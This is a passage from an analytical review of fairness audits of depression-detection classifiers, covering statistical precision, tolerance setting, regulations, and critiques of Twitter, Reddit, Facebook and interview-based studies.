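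The result for race also changed with the analysis. Treatments have different approval guidelines, some harder to apply than others, so the researchers used a regression to compare patients under the same guideline. When they also adjusted for age, the interval for race widened to −5.0 to 5.7 points, just outside the tolerance. When they instead adjusted for socioeconomic status and left out patients whose status was unknown, the interval was −12.7 to 4.2 points. The intervals for sex, age and socioeconomic status stayed within the tolerance in the main adjusted analyses.

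The tolerance and the error measure make this audit less demanding than it looks. If one group's error rate is about 6%, a 5-point tolerance would accept 11% in another group, which is nearly twice as high. The error rate also combines wrong approvals with unnecessary reviews, so one group could have more of its requests delayed even if both groups had the same total error rate.

Anterior's own staff audited a product unrelated to diagnosing depression. The audit illustrates a method but provides no evidence about mental health classifiers.

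### Getting more from a small group

An auditor who can't recruit 1,350 cases per group can still narrow the intervals, but every method requires an assumption or extra fieldwork.

**Partial pooling.** A multilevel model assumes that the groups' true sensitivities vary around a common average, and it moves each group's measured sensitivity toward that average. In its simplest form:

estimate = average + w × (measured − average)

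w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

τ is the standard deviation of the true sensitivities across groups, and SE is the standard error of the group's own measurement. Suppose the average sensitivity is 78% and τ is 5 points. A classifier catches 5 of 10 cases in one group and 280 of 400 in another. The standard errors are about 13 and 2 points, so w, the weight on the group's own measurement, is 0.13 for the small group and 0.85 for the large one. The small group's estimate rises from 50% to 74%, and the large group's from 70% to 71%. The small group's standard error falls from about 13 points to 4.7.

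This gain in precision depends on the small group resembling the others. If the classifier misses half of the small group's cases, the model's interval of 65% to 84% would hide a serious failure. The result also depends heavily on τ, which is hard to estimate from a few groups. If τ were 15 points, the estimate would be 62%. If it were 1 point, the estimate would be 78%, give or take 2 points, almost regardless of the results for the 10 people. That interval would pass an equivalence test with a 5-point tolerance, but only because the auditor assumed near-equality from the start.

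In tests, using regression to help estimate a model's performance in small groups works well on average. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) combined each group's own result with a regression prediction. The combined estimate was consistently more precise than either alone, and it matched the group's own result when the group was large. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 observations. A regression can, for example, estimate sensitivity for older Black women partly from the results for older people, Black people and women. But if the regression has no term for that combination of age, race and gender, it will miss a problem that affects only older Black women.

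*Model-based metrics* (2021) warns that correlations between pooled estimates complicate the measurement of gaps. The usual formula for the standard error of a gap assumes that the estimates are independent. With a Bayesian analysis, an auditor can instead draw thousands of plausible sets of sensitivities from the fitted model and calculate the gap in each set.

**Regression on age or income.** Instead of dividing people into age bands, an auditor can fit a line through everyone's errors:

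absolute error = b₀ + b₁ × age

If 200 people's ages are spread evenly between 25 and 75, and their absolute errors have a standard deviation of 4 PHQ-9 points, a regression of absolute error on age has 80% power to detect a rise of 0.55 points per decade. Comparing people under 50 with people over 50 has the same power only for a rise of at least 0.63 points per decade, and would need about a third more people to match the regression. The regression can also support an equivalence claim. If the estimated slope were zero, its 95% interval would be about ±0.38 points per decade, or ±1.9 points between the ages of 25 and 75.

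For missed cases, the auditor can fit a logistic regression to people with depression only, with s as the sensitivity at a given age:

ln( s / (1 − s) ) = b₀ + b₁ × age

A sensitivity of 85% at age 25 and 70% at 75 would then imply 78% at age 50. Both models assume a steady trend. Adding a squared term for age allows for lower sensitivity among both the youngest and the oldest people, but loses some of the precision gained. Income usually works better on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally, because otherwise a few very rich people can determine the slope.

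Oversampling the minority group can narrow the confidence interval for the gap without adding participants. The audit of 2,000 people had 174 majority cases and 26 minority cases. If the researchers had recruited 1,000 people from each group, they would have expected about 100 cases in each. With true sensitivities of 80% and 65%, the 95% interval for the gap would then extend 12 percentage points on either side of the estimate instead of 19.

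This requires no statistical model, but the extra recruits must be typical of their group. Minority members recruited through a depression clinic may be more severely ill and more used to describing symptoms, which would make their depression easier to detect. The auditor must also reweight the groups when reporting overall performance. In this example, sensitivity would be 72.5% unweighted, but 78% in a population where the minority makes up 13% of the people with depression.

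Combining five audits like the original one would give 130 minority cases, and the interval would extend about 9 points either side of the estimated gap. This assumes that the gap is the same in all five, even if they used different questionnaires or collected different kinds of text. If the true gap varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 6 points, the average gap across five datasets has a standard error of at least 2.7 points, however many people each dataset contains.

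Pooling datasets can create a false gap between groups. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of cases in interviews and 60% in tweets, for both the majority and the minority group. If 80 of 100 majority cases come from interviews but only 20 of 100 minority cases do, the pooled sensitivity is 84% for the majority and 66% for the minority. The auditor should calculate the gap within each dataset and then average the gaps.

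Oversampling is usually the best choice for a new study because it relies least on assumptions about the classifier. The other methods are most useful when the data already exist. Any pooled estimate should appear beside the raw counts.

### Who sets the tolerance

Depression screening has no accepted tolerance for gaps between groups. Some researchers borrow one from the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law. *Statistical inference for individual fairness* (2021) generalizes the rule to require that a model's performance for any group be at least four-fifths of its performance for the best-served group, and uses 1.25 as the matching limit for a ratio of error rates. If the best-served group's sensitivity is 80%, the performance limit allows another group's sensitivity to be as low as 64%, a gap of 16 points. The error limit allows the share of missed cases to rise only from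 20% to 25%, a gap of 5 points. Because the two limits differ this much, the rule can't determine what gap is acceptable in screening.

Selvaraj and colleagues set their tolerance at 5 points because they judged that to be the smallest difference that would matter in their company's line of work. That is a better kind of reason, but a developer benefits from a generous tolerance. An auditor who picks the tolerance after seeing the data can make almost any gap acceptable. In the invented audit with 100 cases per group, a tolerance of 18 points would have led to a verdict of "equivalent".

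It is better to choose the tolerance, the largest gap that counts as negligible, by starting from the number of people it would affect. If a service screens 10,000 members of a minority each year and 10% have depression, a sensitivity 5 percentage points below the majority's means 50 more missed cases a year than equal sensitivity would. Clinicians can judge what happens to people whose depression goes undetected, and members of the affected group should have a say in whether that number is acceptable. The tolerance for false positives can be different because they cause a different harm.

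### What rules and guidelines require

The *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024), a reporting guideline for health prediction models without legal force, contains the clearest request for results by group. Researchers following it should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key groups such as sex and ethnicity, justify their sample size, and state whether they assessed the outcome in the same way across groups. The checklist doesn't specify how large a gap is tolerable or set a minimum number of cases per group, so a study can follow it and still be too small to show anything about a minority.

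In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal funding. A 2024 rule applies this ban to tools that support clinical decisions, with specific duties that took effect in May 2025 (McDermott Will & Schulte, *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, 2025). Health providers must make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools whose inputs measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination (CustomsMobile, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, copy of the rule from February 2026). The rule doesn't require them to measure or publish error rates by group. A classifier that takes only free text may not count as having such an input, although the general ban would still apply.

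Enforcement has also narrowed. LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* reports that in June 2026 the US health department (HHS) stopped enforcing parts of the rule that a court had struck down, which concerned the definition of sex discrimination, not decision tools. A separate 2026 rule may matter more for audits. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) reports that HHS has stopped using disparate impact to establish discrimination under Title VI, the civil rights law covering race, color and national origin. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms one group more than another, which an audit of error rates can reveal. Under the new rule, a racial gap alone is less likely to lead to federal action.

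The EU's AI Act goes further, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. In the text published by the European Commission, Annex IV requires the developer's technical documentation to include accuracy for the specific groups on which the system is meant to be used. Article 13 requires the instructions given to users to include performance by group only "when appropriate". Neither provision sets a limit on how much performance may differ between groups.

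These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A screening tool sold as a medical device would most likely fall under the later date. A general-purpose chatbot that people use on their own may not count as high-risk. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems had been published by then, and it covers quality management.

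The same regulation makes audits easier by letting developers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias. They may do this only when no other data would do, and under strict safeguards. The regulation states that this permission does not oblige them to test systems that are not high-risk.

### What an audit report needs to contain

Readers can interpret an audit only if they can tell what the researchers tested, on whom, and what size of gap they could have found. A report should therefore give:

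- the version of the classifier, any prompt, the threshold, and what happens to a person after a flag;
- the source of the group labels, and how many people had none;
- the reference label, and whether the researchers assessed it in the same way in every group;
- the number of people in each group with and without the condition, as well as the number of posts or records;
- each group's sensitivity and false positive rate, with confidence intervals;
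- the tolerance, who chose it and why, and evidence that they fixed it in advance;
- the interval and minimum detectable gap for each comparison, with a verdict of equivalent, above the tolerance, or undecided;
- every grouping the researchers tried, including groups they merged or dropped;
- the assumptions behind any pooled or adjusted estimate, with the raw counts.

TRIPOD+AI covers much of this list, but not the tolerance or the verdict. For the audit with 26 minority cases, the main result could read: "The classifier caught 139 of 174 majority cases (80%) and 17 of 26 minority cases (65%). The gap was 15 points (95% interval −5 to 34), and the tolerance, fixed in advance, was 5 points. The verdict is undecided."

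## Findings from social media posts

Aguirre and colleagues trained depression classifiers on two sets of Twitter users. With the first set, the classifiers did far worse on women of color than on anyone else. With the second, they did far worse on men of color and best on women of color.

### Two Twitter datasets

The smaller dataset, CLPsych, contains 950 people who tweeted between 2008 and 2013. Half of them had announced a depression diagnosis in a tweet. The other half were chosen from a random pool of users to resemble the first half in inferred age and gender. The larger dataset, Multitask, has longer tweet histories from 1,400 people with a declared diagnosis and 1,400 controls. The datasets have 110 people in common, according to a follow-up study, *Qualitative Analysis of Depression Models by Demographics* (Aguirre and Dredze, 2021).

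Aguirre and colleagues estimated the make-up of a representative dataset by combining survey estimates of depression in each group with the demographics of Twitter's US users. Compared with this estimate, both datasets had too many women and White people. Hispanic users were the most underrepresented, and the CLPsych training data included no Hispanic men.

The classifiers were logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum into a probability. They used word frequencies, older word embeddings, LIWC categories and 50 topics. The researchers inferred each user's race and gender from the tweets. Because there were so few Asian, Black and Hispanic users, they merged them into one group, people of color. They then drew 100 training sets at random from each dataset, trained a classifier on each, and averaged the F1 scores:

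| | CLPsych (950 users) | Multitask (2,800 users) |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Women of color | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| White men | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Men of color | 0.76 | 0.45 |

The classifiers performed worse on women of color in CLPsych and on men of color in Multitask. They performed about as well on men of color in CLPsych as on White users, and better on women of color in Multitask than on any other group. Aguirre and colleagues conclude that the classifiers perform worse on people of color, but a general weakness in classifying tweets by people of color would not produce this pattern.

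The F1 of 0.41 for women of color is certainly very low, but it may partly reflect a low share of people with depression in that group. Tossing a coin for each person gives an F1 of about 0.50 when half the group has depression. Half the people in the datasets have depression overall, but the controls did not match the diagnosed users on race, so the share among women of color could be well below half. A lower share reduces F1 even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. For example, a classifier that catches 75% of cases and wrongly flags 25% of other people has an F1 of 0.75 when half the people are cases and 0.42 when only 12% are.

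Base rates are probably not the whole explanation, because Aguirre and colleagues also found gaps in the error rates themselves, averaged over every pair of groups. The equalized odds difference was 0.21 in CLPsych and 0.13 in Multitask, and the equal opportunity difference was 0.25 and 0.18, respectively. These measures don't depend on the base rate, although chance inflates them when groups are small. The paper describes equal opportunity as equalizing the false positive rate, but the usual definition compares sensitivity, so it is unclear which of the two the reported difference measures. Readers therefore can't tell whether the classifiers mostly missed women of color who had depression or mostly flagged those who didn't, which a screening service would need to know.

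Because Asian, Black and Hispanic women are merged into one group, the score for "women of color" may also depend on how many of each a dataset contained. Differences in those proportions could explain some of the variation between 0.41 and 0.91.

### How precise the scores are

The published 95% intervals are very narrow, at 0.41 ± 0.013 for women of color in CLPsych and 0.77 ± 0.005 for White women. They come from the 100 training sets and almost certainly describe the average of the 100 classifiers, since single classifiers would vary far more. An interval of ±0.013 around that average implies that the individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.07. For men of color in CLPsych, the interval is ±0.035, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.18. A typical classifier could then have scored anywhere from 0.58 to 0.94 for this group, depending on who was in its training set.

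Even this spread leaves out the variation due to which people happened to be in the test data. Suppose the test data included 10 women of color with depression, and a classifier caught 4 of them and raised 5 false alarms. Its F1 would be 0.42. Catching one more woman would raise it to 0.50. The paper's significance tests have the same weakness as its intervals, because they treat 100 classifiers trained on overlapping samples as 100 separate pieces of evidence.

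Small numbers could therefore explain much of the reversal between datasets. So could real differences between the datasets, which cover different people and periods, and the study offers no way to separate the two explanations. Across both datasets, White users' scores stayed between 0.74 and 0.84, while those of people of color ranged from 0.41 to 0.91. A clinic could have estimated roughly how such a classifier would perform on White users, but could have said almost nothing about how it would perform on people of color.

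### Equal numbers and balanced data

Aguirre and colleagues tested whether error rates were higher for people of color because the classifiers had seen too few of them. They trained classifiers on equal numbers of people from each group, then gradually added more people, training 25 classifiers at each size. With equal numbers, error rates were still higher for people of color than for White users. Scores for the smaller groups kept improving even after all their members were in the training data and only members of larger groups were being added, so some of what the classifiers learned from White users must have carried over.

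In a second experiment, the researchers changed the mix of groups in Multitask to match each of three targets: the depression rates in each of the two US surveys that disagree about race, and equal shares for all four groups. The last column below, calculated from their scores, compares men of color with the average of the other three groups.

| Training data | White women | Women of color | White men | Men of color | Shortfall for men of color |
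|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Matched to the DSM-5 survey | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Matched to the PHQ-9 survey | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Equal shares | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

All three versions narrowed the shortfall by a similar amount. With equal shares, most of the narrowing came from losses in the other groups, which averaged 0.13, while men of color gained only 0.03. With the survey-based mixes, men of color gained 0.09 to 0.11, which accounted for slightly more than half of the narrowing, and losses in the other groups accounted for the rest. Every other group did worse under every version, presumably because balancing meant discarding many of the users in the larger groups.

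Aguirre and colleagues single out the equal-shares version as the fairest, citing "considerable improvement" on both error-rate measures. The equal opportunity difference fell from 0.18 to 0.12, but the equalized odds difference only went from 0.13 to 0.12, a change within the paper's own narrow intervals. A developer who reported only the gap between groups would have chosen this version, even though it helped men of color least and its gain of 0.03 for them is small enough to be due to chance.

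In CLPsych, the researchers also trained classifiers on one kind of feature at a time. The gap appeared with each of the four kinds: women of color scored between 0.41 and 0.47, while the other groups scored between 0.55 and 0.77. The LIWC dictionary gave the smallest differences between groups, but it was also the least accurate overall. Most of the narrowing came from lower scores for the other groups, especially men of color, whose score fell from 0.76 with all the features to 0.55 with LIWC alone.

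### Pronouns and boy bands

Earlier research on these datasets had found that people with depression use more first-person pronouns. Aguirre and colleagues checked this within each group. In CLPsych, they found no clear difference between depressed and control users among women or men of color. In Multitask, only men of color showed no difference. These results partly match the F1 scores. Women of color in CLPsych and men of color in Multitask were the two groups with the worst scores, but men of color in CLPsych scored 0.76 despite having no clear pronoun difference.

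Some of these null results probably occurred because the groups were small. CLPsych showed no clear difference in anger words or swearing for any group, including White women, but the larger Multitask dataset did for White users. A marker that appears only in the largest groups of the largest dataset is as likely to reflect statistical power as culture.

The follow-up by Aguirre and Dredze examined what people tweeted about, using a topic model that links topics to depression, to a demographic group, or to neither. One topic linked to depression was about mental health, but others were about the bands One Direction and 5 Seconds of Summer, including hashtags for award-show votes. Those topics reflect who was on Twitter when the researchers collected the data, and they are unlikely to help a classifier identify depression a few years later.

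Posts about One Direction also seem to have contributed to the classifiers' errors. In Multitask, 95% of the One Direction talk by men of color came from misclassified users, compared with 2% for women of color, 9% for White women and 16% for White men. Almost all of that talk by men of color came from users with a declared diagnosis, which suggests that the classifier was missing depressed fans. However, men of color were the smallest group in the dataset, and one or two people who posted about the band very often could easily account for the 95% figure.

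Another topic consisted of words from African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect spoken by many Black Americans. In the CLPsych data, misclassified users accounted for 58% of the topic's use among women of color and 25% among White women. Aguirre and Dredze suspect that the classifier gives the dialect too much weight because its training data contained few examples. They also found AAVE and Arabic topics among users labeled as White women, which they take as a sign that some of the inferred group labels are wrong.

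### Men and women on Reddit

In *Towards Understanding the Role of Gender*, Sherman, Harrigian and colleagues (2021) collected posts from two Reddit forums, AskMen and AskWomen, where many users display their gender next to their name, so they did not have to infer it. They counted people as depressed if they had posted in Reddit's depression forum during 2019, then removed those posts so that the classifier couldn't rely on them. The final sample had 721 depressed men and 613 depressed women, with slightly more controls of each gender.

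Sherman and colleagues trained one model on men and another on women. The model trained on men scored 0.770 on men and 0.702 on women. The model trained on women scored 0.758 on men and 0.707 on women. They conclude that depression is easier to predict in men, and note that the models seemed to overdiagnose women.

Both models were tested on the same users, about 310 men and 265 women, so the two comparisons are less independent than they look. If the scores behave roughly like accuracies, the 95% interval for the larger gap is about −0.4 to 14 points, so even that gap is just short of significance. The label could also be less accurate for one gender. Some people post in a depression forum to ask for help with a friend or relative, and if women do this more often, the models would appear to overdiagnose them.

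Still, the design avoids two problems that affect the Twitter study. The share of depressed users was almost the same for men and women, so base rates can't explain the gap, and neither can a shortage of women in the training data. Among White Twitter users, by contrast, women scored slightly higher than men in both datasets. Together, the studies give no good reason to expect social media classifiers to consistently favor one gender.

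### Black and White users of Facebook

The strongest evidence on race comes from Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*. Participants stated their own race, filled in the PHQ-9 and shared their Facebook posts, so the study didn't have to infer race or rely on self-declared diagnoses. Of the 2,179 people recruited, 2,121 had written at least 300 words, and 438 of those were Black. Rai and colleagues matched Black and White participants on gender and on age in five bands, which left 434 in each group. The matched participants were 38 years old on average, and 76% were women. The median word count was about 14,300 for White participants and 12,600 for Black participants.

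In the whole sample, people with higher PHQ-9 scores used "I", "me" and "my" more, as in earlier research, but this held only for White participants. Black participants used these words more overall, and about equally often whatever their PHQ-9 score. Variation between people was similar in both groups, so Black participants hadn't all reached the same high level. People with lower scores used "we" and "us" more. Aguirre and colleagues' earlier Twitter study had counted "I" and "we" together, which mixed two opposite signals and is a reason to trust this result over theirs.

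The researchers also tested 23 topics that expressed negative emotion and tracked depression in the sample as a whole. Five of them tracked it only among White participants:

- feeling like an outsider ("weirdo", "creep", "belong")
- self-criticism ("mess", "wreck")
- worthlessness ("worthless", "crap")
- being an anxious outsider ("terrified", "shy", "misunderstood")
- despair ("begging", "knees", "hollow")

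The difference between the racial groups was not significant for the other 18 topics, which made up most of the emotional vocabulary associated with depression in this sample.

Rai and colleagues then trained one ridge regression on White participants and another on Black participants to predict PHQ-9 scores from phrases of up to three words, LIWC categories and 2,000 topics. They tested both models on each group, with these correlations between predicted and actual scores:

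| Trained on | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| White users | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Black users | 0.204 | 0.126 |

When BERT embeddings replaced these features, the pattern was the same but every correlation was lower: 0.347 and 0.104 for the model trained on White users, and 0.161 and 0.058 for the model trained on Black users.

Whether the gap in the first row could be chance is a question for Fisher's z-transformation. With 434 people in each group, an approximate calculation gives:

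z = (0.414 − 0.133) / √( 1/431 + 1/431 ) = 0.281 / 0.068 ≈ 4.1

A difference this large would arise by chance far less than once in a thousand studies. In the second row, the model trained on Black users did better on White users (0.204) than on Black users (0.126), but the z is only about 1.2, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. The calculation is approximate because PHQ-9 scores are skewed and the predictions come from cross-validation, in which each of five models predicts scores for the fifth of the people left out of its training. It also treats the trained models as fixed, though a different few hundred Black participants might have produced a better or worse model.

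The difference between groups also looks larger in correlations than in points. PHQ-9 scores in the matched sample had a standard deviation of 6.25, so predicting the average score for everyone would typically be off by 6.25 points. If both groups had that standard deviation, the best predictions based on the posts would typically be off by about 5.75 points for White participants (a correlation of 0.392) and 6.2 points for Black participants (0.132). The posts thus improved predictions by about half a point for White participants and hardly at all for Black participants. Penn Medicine's announcement of the study described the model's performance among White people as strong, but it was strong only compared with the other three results. The correlation is fairly ordinary for this kind of data. *Text-Based Depression Prediction on Social Media Using Machine Learning* cites a correlation of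 0.37 between people's digital traces and their psychological well-being.

The gap would be more noticeable in screening. Suppose 30% of each group have depression and a service flags the 30% of each group with the highest predicted scores. If scores were roughly normal, the service would catch about 47% of cases with a correlation of 0.392 and about 35% with a correlation of 0.132. Flagging people at random would catch 30%.

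### Objections to the Facebook study

Two letters in *PNAS*, which published the study, questioned what it had shown, and Rai and colleagues replied to each. Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, objected that key details were missing, such as the sizes of the training and test sets. The study's supplement partly addresses this by describing the matching, the amount of text and the five-fold cross-validation, which together imply that each model was trained on data from roughly 350 people.

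Wang's more interesting objection concerns the second row of the table, where the model trained on Black users did better on White users. Models normally do best on the kind of data they learned from, so Wang argued that this reversal casts doubt on all the results. The calculation above suggests that the reversal may not be real. If it is, the model could have learned markers that both groups share but that are more reliable in White users. On Reddit, too, the model trained on women did better on men.

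Models transferred about as badly from White users to Black users (0.132) as from Black users to White users (0.204), and the difference between these scores could also be due to chance. The only model that worked reasonably well was the one trained and tested on White users (0.392). The main question is why training on a group's own posts helped White users so much but Black users not at all.

Wang also pointed out that Rai and colleagues used BERT only to produce embeddings. Fine-tuning, which means adjusting the language model itself to the task, usually works better, and a larger model such as RoBERTa might too. This is a fair criticism of the BERT results, which were worse than those from word counts in every cell. But 350 people is a small sample for fine-tuning, and models can perform well without it. Gu and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.69 using embeddings from a version of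 RoBERTa that they had not fine-tuned. Their participants were answering a direct question about depression, so the type of text may matter more than the type of model.

In the letter *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, De Freitas (2024) argued mainly that public posts are a poor place to look for signs of depression. Many people hide their feelings on social media, and Black users may have more reason to do so if admitting to depression exposes them to prejudice as well as stigma. They might write quite differently in private messages or in therapy. He also noted that BERT was trained only on books and Wikipedia, whereas newer models were trained on far more everyday writing, probably including more by Black people. He warned against treating Black Americans as one group because they differ widely in education, income and cultural identity.

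*Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features* gives some independent support to the idea that subject matter affects the link. It found that language was associated with depressive symptoms in young adults' stories about negative events in their lives, but not in their stories about positive ones. If Black and White users post about different kinds of events on Facebook, that alone could produce a racial gap. The Twitter data fit De Freitas's explanation less well. Everyone in the depressed groups had publicly announced a diagnosis, so they were presumably less guarded than most people. Women of color got the best score in one Twitter dataset, as he might predict, but the worst in the other.

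Rai and colleagues suggested two explanations: depression may not show in the language of Black people, or it may show in features they didn't examine, such as tone of voice and speech rate. The first is too strong a conclusion to draw from Facebook posts alone, and even in those posts the correlation of 0.132 was significantly above zero. The paper's claim that the matching rules out other variables is also too strong, because Black and White participants matched on age and gender could still differ in income, education or their reasons for using Facebook.

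More data might help, but it is unclear how much. Rai raised that possibility with Penn Medicine, but also told PhillyVoice (2024) that the problem was "not limited to collecting more data". The study at least partly supports the second statement, because the correlation was 0.392 for White users and 0.126 for Black users even though the groups were equal in size and wrote similar amounts of text. If Black users' posts contain a weaker signal, a model would need more of them to learn it, and might still predict less well for Black users.

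### Newer models and other platforms

Running a current language model on posts by Black and White users who have filled in the PHQ-9 would be the clearest test of De Freitas's point about old models. Recent work has addressed the question indirectly. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested emotion-detection models using 2.7 million tweets from the Los Angeles area. On a labeled sample, GPT and BERT-based models wrongly detected anger more than twice as often in AAVE as in General American English. For SpanEmo, a popular emotion model, the false positive rate was 25% in General American English and 60% in AAVE. The models' anger ratings were also more closely associated with profanity than the judgments of annotators from the AAVE-speaking community were.

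These errors involve labeling tweets as angry, not labeling people as depressed. But anger and swearing are among the categories that earlier Twitter research linked to depression, so a depression classifier that relied on them could raise more false alarms for people who write in AAVE. The result also gives less reason to expect that models trained on more internet text will automatically interpret Black users' posts more accurately.

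Differences between platforms can be much larger than any of the demographic gaps above. *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (2026) is presented as a fairness audit, but it compares sources of text rather than groups of people. BERT's AUC was 98% on a dataset from the data-sharing site Kaggle, 65% on Reddit posts and 60% on tweets. Sensitivity for depression was as much as 83 percentage points lower on Reddit than on the Kaggle data. A gap between Black and White users measured on Facebook may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model performs on another platform, where it might barely work for anyone.

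Researchers have studied age and income less than race and gender. Rai and colleagues controlled for age instead of comparing errors across age groups, and Aguirre and colleagues didn't group users by age, although the Twitter datasets included inferred ages. *Naturalistic Online Language as a Marker of Depression* examines whether Reddit and Bluesky users aged 50 and over with a lifetime diagnosis of depression write more negatively than others their age. A difference would show that the marker exists in older users, but an auditor would still need to compare how many depressed users a classifier misses among older and younger people.

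## Findings from interviews, written answers and medical records

In studies of interviews and written answers, participants can usually state their own gender and race, and the reference label often comes from a questionnaire or a clinician. This avoids two weaknesses of the Twitter research. But interviewing people is slow, so many of these studies include only a few dozen people with depression, and some have fewer than ten from a given minority group.

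### Gender gaps in the DAIC interviews

Junias and colleagues audited two classifiers, Mental-RoBERTa and GPT-4o-mini, on DAIC-WOZ, a widely used set of 189 interviews from the DAIC. They fine-tuned Mental-RoBERTa, a version of RoBERTa with extra training on mental health text, on the transcripts. They cut each transcript into overlapping passages of about 300 words and took a majority vote across the passages. They gave GPT-4o-mini each transcript along with one, three or five labeled interviews as examples, and asked for a yes or no.

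Gender was known for 186 participants. According to the PHQ-8, 23 of the 85 women and 19 of the 101 men had depression. The false positive rates below are derived from the published sensitivities and balanced accuracies.

| | Sensitivity, women | Sensitivity, men | False positive rate, women | False positive rate, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental-RoBERTa | 53% | 39% | 8% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, one example | 81% | 74% | 23% | 36% |
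| GPT-4o-mini, three examples and a fairness instruction | 76% | 76% | 22% | 38% |

In this corpus, switching from the fine-tuned network to the language model seems to have moved the gender gap from missed cases to false alarms. The gap in sensitivity falls from 14 points with Mental-RoBERTa to 7 with GPT-4o-mini given one example, and to about 2 given three or five. This supports Junias and colleagues' conclusion that language models show less gender bias, but the false positive rates do not. They differ by only 2 points for Mental-RoBERTa, while GPT-4o-mini with one example wrongly flagged 36% of men and 23% of women. The study's "equalized odds" score ignores false positives, so the last row of the table has a perfect 1.00 despite a 16-point gap in false positive rates.

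Even that is uncertain with 42 cases. The 95% interval for Mental-RoBERTa's 14-point gap in sensitivity is about −16 to 44 points, and the interval for GPT-4o-mini's 13-point gap in false positives is about −2 to 28. Many of the published p-values are below 0.001, but they come from tests that compare 20 repeated runs on the same participants. With one example, the gap in sensitivity was not significant even in those tests (p = 0.07 with a plain prompt and 0.09 with a prompt that listed signs of depression), though Junias and colleagues describe both gaps as significant.

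Some studies use only part of the corpus, which leaves even fewer cases. *Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health* (Yang, El-Attar and Chaspari, 2024) used 107 speakers, and 17 of the 44 women and 14 of the 63 men counted as depressed. Its models analyzed the sound of the voice, so the results don't apply to text, but a text audit of the same people would have a minimum detectable gap in sensitivity of about 44 percentage points.

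The two papers' depression counts also seem inconsistent. If the 107 speakers are among the 186, only 11 of the other 79 (14%) had depression, compared with 29% of the 107. A difference that large would seldom arise by chance, and neither paper explains it. The researchers may have used different cut-offs for depression. If some people with depression are labelled "healthy" in the larger set, the false positive rates in the table are too high.

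Six of the ten studies reviewed in *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* relied on the same 275 participants from DAIC-WOZ and its extension. Further audits of DAIC-WOZ do little to overcome its small size because they test new models on the same few dozen cases.

### Race in the same interviews

The comparison by race included 21 White, 9 Black and 3 Hispanic participants with depression. Mental-RoBERTa identified 71% of the White cases and 46% of the Black cases. It flagged no Hispanic participants, with or without depression. Missing all three Hispanic cases is compatible with a true sensitivity as high as 62%, the upper limit of the 95% Agresti–Coull interval. The 25-point gap between Black and White participants has a 95% confidence interval of about −13 to 63 points.

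With GPT-4o-mini and one example, balanced accuracy was 0.84 for Black participants, 0.69 for Hispanic participants and 0.66 for White participants. Junias and colleagues correctly report that racial disparities persisted, but the gap between Black and White participants appears to have changed direction. They report a 26-point gap in sensitivity without saying which group's was higher. If it was higher for White participants, the balanced accuracies imply that GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged at least 62% of White participants without depression and at most 6% of Black participants without depression. It is much more likely that sensitivity was higher for Black participants. Only nine Black participants had depression, so each accounts for 11 points of sensitivity, and the gap amounts to two or three people.

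Neither more examples nor different instructions consistently reduced the racial gaps. For Hispanic participants, the fairness score reached 1.00 with five examples and a fairness instruction, but balanced accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.62.

### Two fairness-aware loss functions

Training normally adjusts a network to reduce its average loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. Junias and colleagues tried two replacements. The worst-group loss counts only the group with the highest loss at that point in training:

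L = max over groups of L_g

The fairness-regularized loss keeps the ordinary loss and adds a penalty for the largest difference between any two groups:

L = L_base + λ × max |L_i − L_j|

The researchers chose λ, the weight of the penalty, from values between 0.2 and 0.4. Each cell below gives the sensitivity, then the false positive rate, both again calculated from the published scores.

| Group | Cases | Ordinary loss | Worst-group loss | Fairness-regularized loss |
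|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 23 | 53% / 8% | 82% / 35% | 81% / 63% |
| Men | 19 | 39% / 5% | 73% / 32% | 77% / 65% |
| Black | 9 | 46% / 4% | 74% / 29% | 98% / 85% |
| Hispanic | 3 | 0% / 0% | 88% / 31% | 100% / 84% |
| White | 21 | 71% / 20% | 63% / 33% | 98% / 84% |

The model trained with the fairness-regularized loss had almost equal sensitivity across races because it flagged nearly everyone. Its fairness scores were 0.98 and 1.00, but it also flagged 84% of people without depression, which is too many for it to be useful for screening.

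The worst-group loss did better. It detected many more cases among both women and men, but it also produced about five times as many false alarms, and balanced accuracy hardly changed (0.73 for women before and after, from 0.67 to 0.70 for men). The loss function may not explain all the extra cases detected. In the gender analysis, the correction also included cutting the data to 19 people in each combination of gender and diagnosis, which raised the share of people with depression from 23% to 50%. A network trained on such a sample will tend to flag more people whatever its loss function.

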